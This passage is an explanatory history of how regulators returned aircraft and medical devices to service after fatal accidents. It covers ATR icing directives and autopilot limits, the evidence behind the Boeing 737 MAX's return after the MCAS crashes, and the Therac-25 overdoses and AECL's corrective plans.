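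The permission ran only until 1 June 1995. By then each aircraft needed an FAA-approved modification that prevented the dangerous ice from forming, or it would again be banned from flying in forecast or reported icing. The consequences of delay had been much milder for the Metro. The date was also well chosen, because airlines could use their ATRs for the rest of the winter but needed the modification before the next one. ATR issued instructions for fitting larger boots on 20 March, ten weeks before the deadline.

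### What the larger boots settled

In the January directive, the FAA said it wanted new hardware because operating limitations "may not have the desired long term effect". Special procedures and training would do in the short term, but, citing a better understanding of human factors, it believed that design changes protected people better in the long run. It had made much the same argument in 1989, when it proposed making the vortex generators compulsory.

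Directive 96-09-28, issued on 24 April 1996 and in force from 11 June, required the larger boots on all 158 ATRs registered in the United States. Airlines had six months to fit them. Fitting them took about 52 hours of work on an ATR-42 and 96 on an ATR-72.

In January 1995 the FAA had asked for a modification that would prevent hazardous ice in freezing rain and freezing drizzle, but in 1996 it explained that it did not intend the larger boots to protect the aircraft in all such conditions. Wind tunnel work, flights in natural icing and more tanker tests had shown that the boots could handle the drops thought to have been present at Roselawn. One commenter objected that the tanker tests before and after the modification had not used identical conditions and had covered only a narrow range of drop sizes. The FAA answered that the boots, the procedures and the visual cue together provided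 enough protection.

The NTSB agreed that the risk had fallen but doubted that pilots could control the aircraft in every natural combination of drop size, temperature, speed and flap setting. It wanted ATR to test changes to the roll controls and, if they worked, the FAA to require them on every ATR. Those changes would have addressed the aileron's tendency to reverse, rather than just one trigger for it, as the de-icing boots did.

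So the design change did not replace the procedures, and some of the limits became permanent.

| Directive | Flight in icing | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| T94-25-51, 9 December 1994 | None in forecast or reported icing | Off in any icing met by accident and in moderate or greater turbulence; off while the pilot corrects abnormal roll trim |
| 95-02-51, 11 January 1995 | Allowed until 1 June on four conditions, but not in known or forecast freezing rain or drizzle | December limits lifted for airlines that met the conditions |
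| 96-09-28, in force 11 June 1996 | Allowed, but crews must seek a way out at once when ice covers much of a side window | Off when ice covers much of a side window, or when roll trim is abnormal in icing |

The final directive also dropped the special forecasting system. The FAA had concluded that forecasters could not reliably locate freezing drizzle away from weather stations, so it relied on what the crew could see from the cockpit. This is probably more dependable than a forecast, but the NTSB pointed out that pilots' reports and earlier incidents showed that ice can form behind the boots without any appearing on the side windows.

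### When to switch the autopilot off

Pilots could thus use the autopilot again in ordinary icing, but not in severe icing. The FAA put similar limits on other turboprops with inflatable de-icing boots and unpowered ailerons. It did so after a review in which pilots tested how various types rolled with an artificial ice shape on the wing (FAA, 1996). European regulators later left a narrower autopilot limit on the 737 MAX.

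Several manufacturers objected to the limit on autopilot use. Embraer said that flight tests had shown its EMB-120 could safely leave freezing drizzle with the autopilot on. Saab said that its autopilot warned of abnormal trim early enough for the crew to act. Raytheon, which made Beech aircraft, argued that the rule would take away help just when pilots most needed it. The FAA kept the limit, replying that the autopilot would hide unusual forces in these conditions and that crews would have to fly by hand only for the short time it took to leave them. It did delete advice that pilots consider hand-flying whenever they could see any ice, which ATR had called too restrictive.

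The NTSB wanted pilots to take over much sooner than under the FAA's rule, which depended on the crew recognising that the icing was severe or noticing a trim problem. On 9 January 1997 an EMB-120 flown by Comair rolled without a command and crashed near Monroe, Michigan, and the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) listed autopilot use in icing among the safety issues. The board then recommended that crews of all turboprop airliners disengage the autopilot whenever they activate the anti-ice systems. Pilots would then already have been flying by hand when a ridge of ice began to form.

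In January 2006 the autopilot of an American Eagle Saab 340 shut off in icing over California, and the plane lost 5,000 feet before its crew recovered. AIN's *Icing and autopilot related incidents* (2009) reports that the next version of the recommendation made an exception for "intermittent periods of high workload". This exception addressed part of the manufacturers' case. Embraer and Saab had both resisted the 1996 limit, and a type from each had now had a serious upset in icing, though neither event alone disproves what either company said about its own autopilot.

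The FAA never turned the recommendation into a general rule, according to AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing*, from the same year. In an advisory circular, the FAA accepted that the autopilot could hide the effects of ice, but it only suggested that pilots "consider periodically disengaging" it, or watch it closely if they were too busy to hand-fly. In 2006 the FAA did order hand-flying in icing on one type, the single-engine Cessna Caravan. An airline pilot told AIN that a general ban could have unintended consequences because the workload in icing is sometimes extremely high. The objection is serious, and periodic hand-flying is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on crews choosing to check while everything still seems normal, which the crew of flight 4184 had no reason to do.

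### Voepass and the limits of procedure

On 9 August 2024, an ATR-72 flown by the Brazilian airline Voepass lost control in icing and crashed in Vinhedo, near São Paulo, killing all 62 people aboard. CENIPA, Brazil's accident investigation body, published its final report in July 2026 and classified the accident as icing, system failure and loss of control. The aircraft had flown into conditions favourable to severe icing, its de-icing system failed repeatedly, and the pilots switched it on and off several times, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Brazil report cites icing, pilot actions, safety culture in deadly Voepass crash*.

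The Voepass plane stalled into a flat spin, so its crash is less relevant to aileron reversal than to the FAA's doubts about relying on procedures. The flight recorders indicated that the crew had recognised heavy ice on the airframe, as *Probe Reveals Cause of Plane Crash That Killed 62* reports. Three increasingly urgent low-speed alerts preceded the loss of control, according to Aviation Week's *Voepass Crash Probe Spotlights De-icing System, Flight Crew Procedures*. Despite these cues, the crew did not get the aircraft out of danger in time.

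UKFSC's *ATR 72 Loss of Control in Flight*, a summary of the final report, attributes the accident to a combination of causes, including a known defect in the de-icing system and the crew's ineffective response as performance fell. The investigators wanted a review of how icing alerts are ranked in the cockpit, and they wanted the Brazilian regulator to spread the lessons about "normalisation of deviation", the habit of treating departures from the rules as ordinary. ATR (2026) responded that the accident showed how essential it was to follow maintenance, operating and training requirements. That is true, but the FAA had hoped that better hardware would reduce the reliance on such compliance. Some reliance remains because de-icing boots of any size work only if the airline maintains the system.

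## What evidence put the Boeing 737 MAX back in the air?

After the Roselawn crash, the FAA concluded that procedures were a poor long-term substitute for better hardware. In November 2018, after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed and killed 189 people, the FAA relied on a procedure to keep the type flying. Another MAX crashed four months later, killing 157, and regulators grounded the whole fleet. The FAA lifted its grounding order 20 months later, but first Boeing had to show that the aircraft no longer depended on pilots reacting quickly to a flight-control fault.

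### How one faulty vane could force the nose down

The software at fault, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the *horizontal stabiliser*, the small wing at the tail. Tilting the stabiliser, or *trimming* it, pushes the nose up or down and keeps it there. Pilots use the control column to move the *elevators*, hinged panels along the stabiliser's rear edge that also raise and lower the nose.

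The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and without MCAS it did not meet every rule on how an airliner must handle as it approaches a stall. MCAS brought it into compliance by trimming the nose down at high angles of attack. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes flight tests in which the agency confirmed that a MAX without MCAS stays stable and can land safely. The aircraft still needed MCAS to comply fully with the handling rules, so regulators could not leave it off the way the Metro had left off automatic driving.

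Two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, measure the angle of attack. The original MCAS used the reading from only one of them. If that reading was wrongly high, the following could happen:

1. With the pilots flying by hand and the flaps up, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down by a fixed amount.
2. A pilot pressed an electric trim switch to bring the nose back up, then released it.
3. Releasing the switch reset MCAS.
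4. Five seconds later, if the reading was still high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser again.

Each command moved the stabiliser by the same amount, however far it had already tilted. Unless the pilot fully undid each movement, the tilt built up until the elevators could no longer counter it.

The same false reading set off the *stick shaker*, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and could corrupt the airspeed and altitude displays. An "AOA DISAGREE" message should have alerted the crew when the two angle-of-attack (AOA) vanes gave different readings. Because of an error, it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional AOA indicator.

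Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS movement as a "major" failure. The more serious categories, hazardous and catastrophic, would have required a more rigorous analysis. EASA concluded that Boeing missed the danger of relying on one vane because of weaknesses in its safety assessments. When EASA first approved the MAX, nobody had made clear to the agency that MCAS was new or critical.

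### Flying on after Lion Air

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew a MAX from Denpasar to Jakarta. Mechanics had just fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor, which a repair shop had miscalibrated. The stick shaker ran for the whole flight, and the plane automatically trimmed nose-down three times before the crew used the cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric trim. They landed safely. Mechanics then flushed parts of the air-pressure sensing system, and a ground test gave a satisfactory result. The next morning the plane took off as flight 610 and crashed into the Java Sea, killing everyone aboard.

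Within a week, investigators had evidence of a possible contributing factor. According to FAA (2020), the agency's summary of its review, the FAA made a preliminary risk assessment on 5 November and decided it had to act urgently. Two days later it issued an emergency airworthiness directive, 2018-23-51, requiring crews to use a revised runaway stabiliser procedure under certain conditions. EASA endorsed the directive the same day. The FAA intended it as an interim measure and told Boeing to work on the software.

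In a fuller analysis from December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a software fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years. The US House transportation committee made the analysis public a year later.

Investigators had found the false reading quickly, and the Denpasar crew had shown that the cut-out switches could save the aircraft, which supported keeping the MAX in service. But a risk estimate averaged over decades gave little assurance about the months Boeing needed to change the software. Any such estimate also depends on how many crews will recognise the failure in time, and only one of the two Lion Air crews that had faced it had survived.

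### Why the procedure did not prevent the second crash

Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, its left angle-of-attack vane indicated 74.5 degrees and its right vane 15.3. The left stick shaker started. After the autopilot disengaged, the flight recorder captured four automatic nose-down commands, three of which moved the stabiliser. The crew countered them with the electric trim and carried out the runaway stabiliser checklist, including the cut-out switches. That left the manual trim wheel, which the crew confirmed was not working. The aircraft crashed about six minutes into the flight.

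The manual trim wheel gets harder to turn as an aircraft flies faster, because the air presses harder on the stabiliser. EASA's later version of the procedure advises crews to slow down to make trimming easier, and lets both pilots turn the wheel together. To recover safely, a crew had to bring the nose back into trim electrically before using the cut-out switches. If they used the switches too early, they could be left with a badly tilted stabiliser and only the wheel to move it.

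The crews also had to work out what was wrong while the column shook and the instruments disagreed. EASA concluded that the many alerts in both accidents had made it harder for crews to identify the cause and respond in time. The crews had not been adequately trained on how MCAS behaved, and they did not react as Boeing had assumed they would. Later simulator tests confirmed that the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which a failed vane eventually forces a crew to use, created an excessive workload. The FAA had treated the runaway stabiliser as a matter of following the right procedure, but the failure also made it hard for crews to tell which procedure applied.

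China's regulator stopped MAX flights the day after the crash, and EASA followed on 12 March. The FAA waited until 13 March, when it had satellite tracking data that resembled the Lion Air recording and wreckage showing that the plane had been configured so that MCAS could activate. The agency had then identified a possible common cause but did not yet have a tested fix.

### Seven problems and their fixes

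The FAA identified seven problems that Boeing had to resolve before the aircraft could return.

| Problem | Fix |
|---|---|
| A false reading from one vane could activate MCAS | The software uses both vanes and guards against activation by a failed one |
| MCAS reset itself and kept trimming | It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and must see a low angle before acting again |
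| Repeated commands could overpower the elevators | The software stops trimming while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft |
| Crews could not manage the trimming and the other effects of a failed vane | Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures and proposed more training, besides changing the software |
| The AOA DISAGREE message did not work on every aircraft | Boeing made it standard |
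| A rare fault in a flight control computer could also move the stabiliser | A monitor compares the two computers and shuts down erroneous commands |
| A miscalibrated sensor could leave the repair shop unnoticed | The repair manual requires a final independent check, and airlines had to test both sensors on each aircraft |

The three changes to MCAS overlap. Comparing the vanes' readings should stop MCAS from acting on a false one. If it acts anyway, it can do so only once, and the pilots keep enough control to fly the aircraft. Boeing's changes address both the trigger and what the control surface can do afterwards, unlike the ATR's larger de-icing boots.

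Boeing and the FAA identified the computer fault listed in the table during a wider safety analysis after the accidents. The FAA classed the fault as extremely remote, but if it occurred, a pilot would still have had to intervene in time. The agency now required that after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight should not depend on "the timeliness of the flightcrew" in carrying out an emergency procedure. This reversed the reasoning behind the November 2018 directive, which had relied on crews to stop a runaway stabiliser themselves.

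EASA's review also showed that a failure in one bundle of wires between the cockpit and the stabiliser could cause a runaway, whatever the software commanded. The rules in force when the FAA first certified the MAX should have excluded this layout. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service.

### How much of the evidence came from Boeing

The FAA retained every decision on whether the MCAS changes complied with its rules. More than 40 engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff worked on the review full-time, and the agency counted over 60,000 hours of work in total. It said the review took more than 22 months, which was longer than the grounding because work on the software had begun after the first crash.

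FAA staff carried out about 50 hours of flight or simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's own testing. Regulators usually rely on the manufacturer in this way because it has the engineers and the test aircraft. But foreign regulators reviewed the same Boeing data, so each approval did not rest on a separate set of evidence. The regulators' own simulator sessions and flights therefore matter more than one would expect from so few hours.

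Even 4,000 hours could not show directly how often a rare failure would occur. The regulators relied instead on analyses of how the system could fail and on tests in which pilots handled the most important failures. These tests can show whether an aircraft stays controllable after a known failure if the test pilots react roughly as airline crews would. Boeing had previously misjudged how crews would react, so EASA reviewed every assumption about crew reactions in the new design.

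The FAA invited nine other aviation authorities to join the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which assessed how the FAA had originally certified the flight controls. The FAA also set up a Technical Advisory Board of experts who had taken no part in that certification, several of them from other US government agencies. The board reviewed Boeing's proposed fixes, and the FAA and Boeing adopted its recommendations. The board's review was more useful for deciding whether to return the aircraft to service, because even sound criticism of the old certification does not show that the new design works. The FAA also considered recommendations from the NTSB and the Indonesian investigators, and findings from a special committee of the US Department of Transportation.

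The European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators joined the FAA in evaluating the new procedures and training. The new training covered MCAS, a runaway stabiliser, unreliable airspeed and several alerts at once, and crews had to practise these in a simulator. The original training had not adequately explained what MCAS did.

### What each aircraft had to pass

The FAA's directive of November 2020, numbered 2020-24-02, listed the work that each aircraft needed. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2021-0039* (2021) compares the European requirements with it paragraph by paragraph. Under both directives, airlines had to:

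- install the new software and confirm that both flight control computers had it
- update the cockpit display software
- reroute the stabiliser wiring
- test the angle-of-attack sensors, using a fixture to hold each vane in position and check its reading
- make an *operational readiness flight* without passengers

Under EASA's directive, mechanics had to correct any fault found on the readiness flight before the aircraft flew again. The agency also shortened the list of equipment that could be out of order at take-off. A MAX could no longer take off with both autopilots broken, or without the speed trim function, which includes MCAS.

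The sensor test was a response to the miscalibrated sensor in the Lion Air case. The new software compares two sensors, but this does not make either of them accurate. The test and the extra check at the repair shop reduced the chance that the software would receive readings from a bad sensor.

The FAA also took over the final inspection of new aircraft. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and kept that restriction in place for several years after it let the aircraft fly again. Boeing got the authority back more than six years after the crashes, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*.

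### Why Europe wrote its own directive

In 2018 EASA endorsed the FAA's emergency directive within a day, but it declined to adopt the FAA's directive of November 2020 and issued its own on 27 January 2021. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reported that the Canadian and Brazilian regulators had also cleared the aircraft by then, and that China's was the only major authority that had not.

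EASA had set four conditions for the aircraft's return. It had to understand the two accidents well enough, approve Boeing's design changes and make them mandatory, complete an independent review of the wider design, and make sure crews were adequately trained. EASA judged that the Ethiopian investigators' interim report sufficiently explained the technical circumstances of the second crash.

The wider review was the most demanding condition. EASA looked for weaknesses like those of MCAS in the rest of the flight controls and in connected systems, including the displays, alerts, autopilot and air data sensors. It examined the hazard assessments for six systems and found no potential unsafe condition in them, but found enough problems to question whether Boeing had followed accepted practice. When EASA pilots flew some of Boeing's failure scenarios in a simulator, the results did not always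 match what Boeing had documented.

EASA wrote that its concerns about how Boeing had developed MCAS were "not an isolated case". It still approved the return because its own repeat evaluations had revealed no unsafe condition, and it required Boeing to improve its methods for later aircraft. This was reasonable, but because the concerns went beyond MCAS, the agency's own tests mattered more. Those tests covered a selection of failure scenarios, so an error in a scenario that nobody re-evaluated could have gone undetected.

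The pandemic also limited access to Boeing's engineering simulator. For one failure of the stabiliser trim system, EASA relied partly on other regulators' tests and planned to finish its own after the aircraft returned to service.

The two directives agreed on the main repairs, but EASA added requirements concerning the crew. Airlines had to put coloured caps on the circuit breakers for the stick shakers, so that pilots could find the right one and silence a false warning. The flight manual gained general instructions on dividing work and ranking alerts in an emergency. EASA's directive also required pilot training, and it barred trainers from teaching manual trimming in a simulator whose wheel did not reproduce the forces well enough.

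### One second and a prohibited approach

EASA's review of the autopilot produced two limits that the FAA's directive did not include. One concerned approaches flown on a single autopilot channel. The crew must have the autopilot off below a certain height, called the *minimum use height*, because if it failed and suddenly moved the controls the wrong way, the pilots would need time to recognise the failure and enough height to recover.

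When EASA first approved the MAX, the calculation of the autopilot's minimum use height allowed pilots half a second to recognize a failure. EASA later found that Boeing's documents and analyses did not justify this, and raised the figure to one second. In simulated autopilot failures on approach, the aircraft lost 8 feet of height with no delay. With a delay of up to a second, the 737-8 lost 31 feet and the longer 737-9 lost 35 feet. The directive set their minimum use heights at 111 and 130 feet above the ground, respectively.

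EASA added the half-second because Boeing had not supported its own number. Nothing in EASA's account suggests that it had measured pilots and found them slower than Boeing assumed. Before the crashes, regulators had accepted Boeing's assumptions about how fast crews would respond to MCAS. This time EASA put the burden of proof on the company, even for a change that had little effect on airlines.

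The other limit concerned RNP AR (Required Navigation Performance – Authorisation Required) approaches, which follow precise, sometimes curved paths and can take an aircraft between mountains or around obstacles. Boeing had not run suitable simulator or flight tests of how sensor failures affected these approaches on the MAX. EASA tested several failures in a full flight simulator, and the results did not fully show that the aircraft met its requirements.

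EASA's *Boeing 737-8, 737-8200 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021) explains why. If a single angle-of-attack sensor fails during such an approach, the pilots lose all the flight guidance that shows them how to stay on the path. They then cannot ensure that the aircraft stays within the permitted distance to either side, which could be dangerous near high ground. EASA prohibited the approaches until Boeing completed further work to show compliance. The ban also covered foreign airlines flying the MAX into Europe and was still in force in April 2021, when EASA extended it to a new version, the 737-8200.

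This operating limitation was well chosen because it prohibited only the kind of flight for which the evidence was insufficient and still allowed ordinary approaches. It also shows that the new software had not made a vane failure harmless. MCAS would no longer push the nose down, but the crew could still lose important information when they needed it.

### Critics of the return

Some critics thought the regulators had fixed MCAS but left the larger weakness in place. In June 2020 Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who had earlier filed an internal ethics complaint, wrote to a US Senate committee that the MAX had systemic design problems that Boeing needed to fix before the plane flew again. He had favoured *synthetic airspeed*, a system that calculates speed from other measurements and can therefore expose a faulty sensor.

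Others had expected EASA to insist on something similar. AirInsight's *EASA endorses FAA modifications, adding only minor additional restrictions* reports that many observers were disappointed when it did not.

EASA largely agreed with the diagnosis, finding that successive versions of the 737 had become more dependent on angle-of-attack data and that the MAX relied heavily on crews to manage the failure of a single sensor. But it disagreed about when this weakness had to be fixed. With the new software, a failed sensor could no longer cause a runaway stabiliser, and the revised checklist and training made the workload manageable. EASA therefore did not regard the remaining weakness as an unsafe condition, and agreed with Boeing that the improvement would come later.

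This answer is stronger for MCAS than for the workload. Several layers of software now guard against a runaway, and none of them depends on pilots reacting quickly. To deal with confusion, pilots still rely on a checklist, simulator practice and a circuit breaker they can pull. EASA had tested these measures, but they are the same kind of measure as the procedure that failed in 2019, even if the danger they address is much smaller.

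Families of people killed in the Ethiopian crash condemned the FAA's decision to lift the grounding. The passenger group FlyersRights sued the agency for the technical documents behind the fix so that independent experts could check them, but in 2023 a federal appeals court allowed the FAA to withhold Boeing's confidential information. The FAA had published a long summary of its review and shared Boeing's data with foreign regulators, but neither step let outside engineers repeat the analysis. Readers of the summary can see which problem each fix was meant to solve, but they must take on trust much of the evidence that the fixes work.

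### What Boeing could finish later

EASA let Boeing postpone work on anything EASA did not consider an unsafe condition. Some of the delays had little effect on safety. For example, new maintenance checks look for hidden failures in the flight controls, but the first would be due only after several thousand flight hours, so EASA could complete the details of the checks after the aircraft returned. The FAA ordered additional maintenance requirements of this kind in June 2021 (*Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, 2021).

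Boeing's less routine work included a full study, with the FAA and EASA, of how well crews coped with the cockpit alerts, which it had 12 months to complete. The MAX had inherited its alerting system from older 737s, and under the rules Boeing could certify it without meeting the latest standard, which would have led to a modern centralised system. EASA accepted the old system partly because long service on the previous generation of 737s had not revealed an unsafe condition. Boeing also had to update several of the original safety analyses, for checking during EASA's review of the 737-10, the largest MAX.

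The most important postponed item was the improvement to angle-of-attack data. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each vane moves as it should at particular moments. During take-off, for instance, a healthy vane briefly swings to a high reading as the nose comes up and settles near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. After a bird strike, a vane may jump to a very high reading and lose the electric current that keeps ice off it.

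When a vane fails one of these checks, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value. The display shows "AOA FAIL" and identifies the left or right vane, so the crew can skip a long checklist. This is better than comparing the two vanes, which would show only that they differ and leave the crew to work out which is wrong. Boeing also added a switch for turning off the stick shaker, which Canada's regulator had demanded when it supported the aircraft's return.

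Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous generation of 737s for failed angle-of-attack sensors. They concluded that one of the new monitors would have caught every failure they found. Test pilots also simulated failures in flight, and the monitors detected them. The search covered far more flying than any test programme could, and the older 737s kept flying throughout the MAX grounding. The search is weaker evidence about future failures, because engineers can design monitors around failures they already know about. Boeing's account doesn't include a false-alarm rate, which matters because a false alarm could make the system discard data from a working sensor.

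The improvement took much longer than the fixes for MCAS. The ATR's interim permission had expired on a fixed date, but EASA tied the new system to the 737-10's approval, so delays to that aircraft also delayed the system. In December 2022 the US Congress waived a deadline that would have imposed a new standard for cockpit alerts on the 737-7 and 737-10. In return, it required Boeing's improvements across the MAX fleet within three years of the 737-10's certification, as Air Freight News reported in *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*.

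The law described in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) requires the MAX to have an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way to turn off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents. One year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, it may no longer issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX whose design lacks them. Two years after that, no MAX may fly without them.

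The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October 2026, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it (Associated Press, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026). The deadlines are therefore October 2027 for newly built aircraft and October 2029 for those already in service (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). Some MAXs may carry passengers for almost nine years after the FAA lifted the grounding before they receive a system that can show the crew which vane has failed.

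## What had to change before the Therac-25 could treat patients again?

Regulators let the 737 MAX return once its software could no longer tilt the stabiliser further than pilots could counter. In 1987, US and Canadian regulators had asked for similar changes to the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. Its manufacturer, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), kept assuring clinics that the machine was safe, and they kept returning it to use. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account, based on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

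### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a target. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays but absorbed so much of them that the machine needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment. Electron treatment used no target or filter, and magnets spread the weaker beam over the treatment area.

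A turntable carried both sets of equipment and rotated the right one into place. In its third position, a mirror and an ordinary light showed the operator where the beam would fall, and the beam was supposed to be off. If the machine fired its strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, concentrated electrons could hit the patient.

The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this. Its computer only added convenience to a machine that could run without one. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and left out some of the hardware protection, because software could now check the turntable. One programmer had written that software over several years, building on code from an older machine. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It also estimated the probability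 of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

After some faults, the machine shut down and needed a complete reset. After others, it only paused, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key, up to five times. Pauses were routine, and a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The error messages were often just a number that the operator's manual did not explain.

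### A fast correction and a counter that returned to zero

The first of the two known faults depended on how quickly an operator typed. An operator might enter "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, reach the bottom of the screen, then move the cursor back up to correct the letter. The software ran several tasks at once, and one of them treated the prescription as complete when the cursor first reached the bottom. That task then began setting the beam's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. Because of a programming mistake, it checked for corrections only while setting the first magnet. If the operator finished her correction after that but within the eight seconds, the beam kept its X-ray settings.

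Another task did read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The screen now showed a proper electron prescription, but the beam was far too strong for it. The error occurred only when the operator typed quickly. Programmers call this a *race condition* because the result depends on which of several simultaneous processes finishes first.

The second fault was in the check on the turntable's position. While the machine waited for everything to be ready, the software ran one routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter each time. It checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so the 256th addition returned it to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment with the mirror still in place, the machine could fire at full energy with no target and nothing to spread the beam.

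The Therac-20 contained the first fault too. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his machine blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it. He traced the failures to the unusual ways beginners edited prescriptions. The machine's protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt. The same error killed patients on the Therac-25, which makes this about as close to a controlled comparison as accident records offer.

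### Back in use after each overdose

The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. The patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with around 200 in a typical treatment. He asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and after three days its engineers said no. AECL changed nothing, and the clinic kept using the machine.

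On 26 July, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five times during one treatment, each time showing that it had given no dose. The operator kept pressing the key to proceed, which was standard procedure. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The patient died of her cancer that November, but the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a hip replacement had she lived.

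AECL could not reproduce the failure. It suspected one of the small switches that report the turntable's position, so it changed the design to tolerate a single failed switch and added a software check. It then told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Even if that figure was right for the switches, it did not cover the rest of the machine. The company admitted in its report to the FDA, the US medical device regulator, that it could not be sure of the cause, but clinics returned to normal operation.

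A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor for the turntable. In November 1985, Canada's radiation protection bureau asked AECL to add an independent interlock and to make the machine end treatment after a dose-rate fault. AECL reduced the permitted restarts from five to three but did not install the interlock.

The third overdose happened in December 1985 at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, on a machine that AECL had modified three months earlier. A woman developed a striped red burn on her hip, and the staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL replied that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the burn, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital recorded "cause unknown". Its physicist later explained that, after such a large claimed improvement, the staff had not believed the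 machine could be at fault. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her textbook on system safety, AECL used the same figure to dismiss the report. Claiming that figure was therefore harmful in itself, because it gave both the hospital and AECL a reason to stop looking for the cause.

On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator corrected an "x" to an "e" and turned on the beam. The machine paused, displaying "Malfunction 54" and indicating a large underdose, and she pressed the key to proceed. The intercom was broken and the video monitor unplugged, so she did not know that her patient was in pain. The second shot hit him as he tried to get up. Simulations suggested he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, and he died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction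 and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An independent firm found no electrical fault, and the centre resumed treatment on 7 April without another explanation for the accident.

Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died on 1 May. This time the centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service at once. He and the operator repeated what she had done until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, which took practice because they had to type so fast. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager told them how fast to type.

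On 15 April AECL sent all users a letter telling them to stop editing with the up-arrow key, remove its cap and fix its contacts open with electrical tape. Anyone who made a mistake would have to retype the whole prescription. Unlike the pilot procedure that the FAA issued after the Lion Air crash, this fix did not require anyone to react correctly in an emergency, but it blocked only one route to an overdose. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. On 2 May it declared the machine defective and demanded a proper notice and a corrective action plan, but treatment continued.

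The sixth overdose happened on 17 January 1987, again at Yakima. The operator had used the mirror position to check the patient's alignment, and the counter fault let the beam come on with the turntable still in that position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the intended 86. He already had terminal cancer and died in April of complications related to the overdose. AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents nine months earlier would have prevented this one, but AECL had not yet installed them.

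Poor reporting prolonged the series of accidents. The law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries, and AECL told both Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar cases. Each clinic therefore judged its machine on its own record, which was nearly spotless. The Tyler centre, for example, had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident.

### Clinics stop routine treatment

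On 10 February 1987 the FDA asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop using the Therac-25 for routine therapy until the company had completed an approved plan. Canada's health department made a similar request. If AECL could not explain how to operate the machine safely, it had to tell its customers so. AECL wrote to them on 20 February, twenty months after the first overdose.

Clinics could still treat a patient whose need outweighed the risk, with extreme caution. Unlike an airline passenger, who can wait for another plane, a cancer patient may be harmed by a delay, so a total ban would also have harmed patients.

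According to Leveson and Turner, the FDA official in charge of radiological products explained in an internal memorandum why the agency no longer thought repairing the known faults was enough. His staff could not find every way the software might fail. They already knew of two more flaws. Certain editing keys could start the beam, and the machine could replace a very low dose with a preset value without notifying the operator. He thought AECL's plan would probably correct the Tyler faults, but he was not confident in the system as a whole.

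AECL submitted the plan six times.

| AECL's submission | Main contents | FDA's response |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 13 June 1986 | Fix for the Tyler fault; faster shutdown, both in software and by a separate circuit | Agreed with the direction, but wanted details of the software and a test plan |
| Revision 1, 12 November 1986 | Twelve more software changes; a test plan | Refused to let some dose-rate and beam-tilt faults merely pause treatment; wanted clearer warnings and rigorous tests after every later change |
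| Revision 2, 22 December 1986 | Accepted the points on dose faults and warnings | After the second Yakima accident, called the plan insufficient without a hardware interlock on the turntable |
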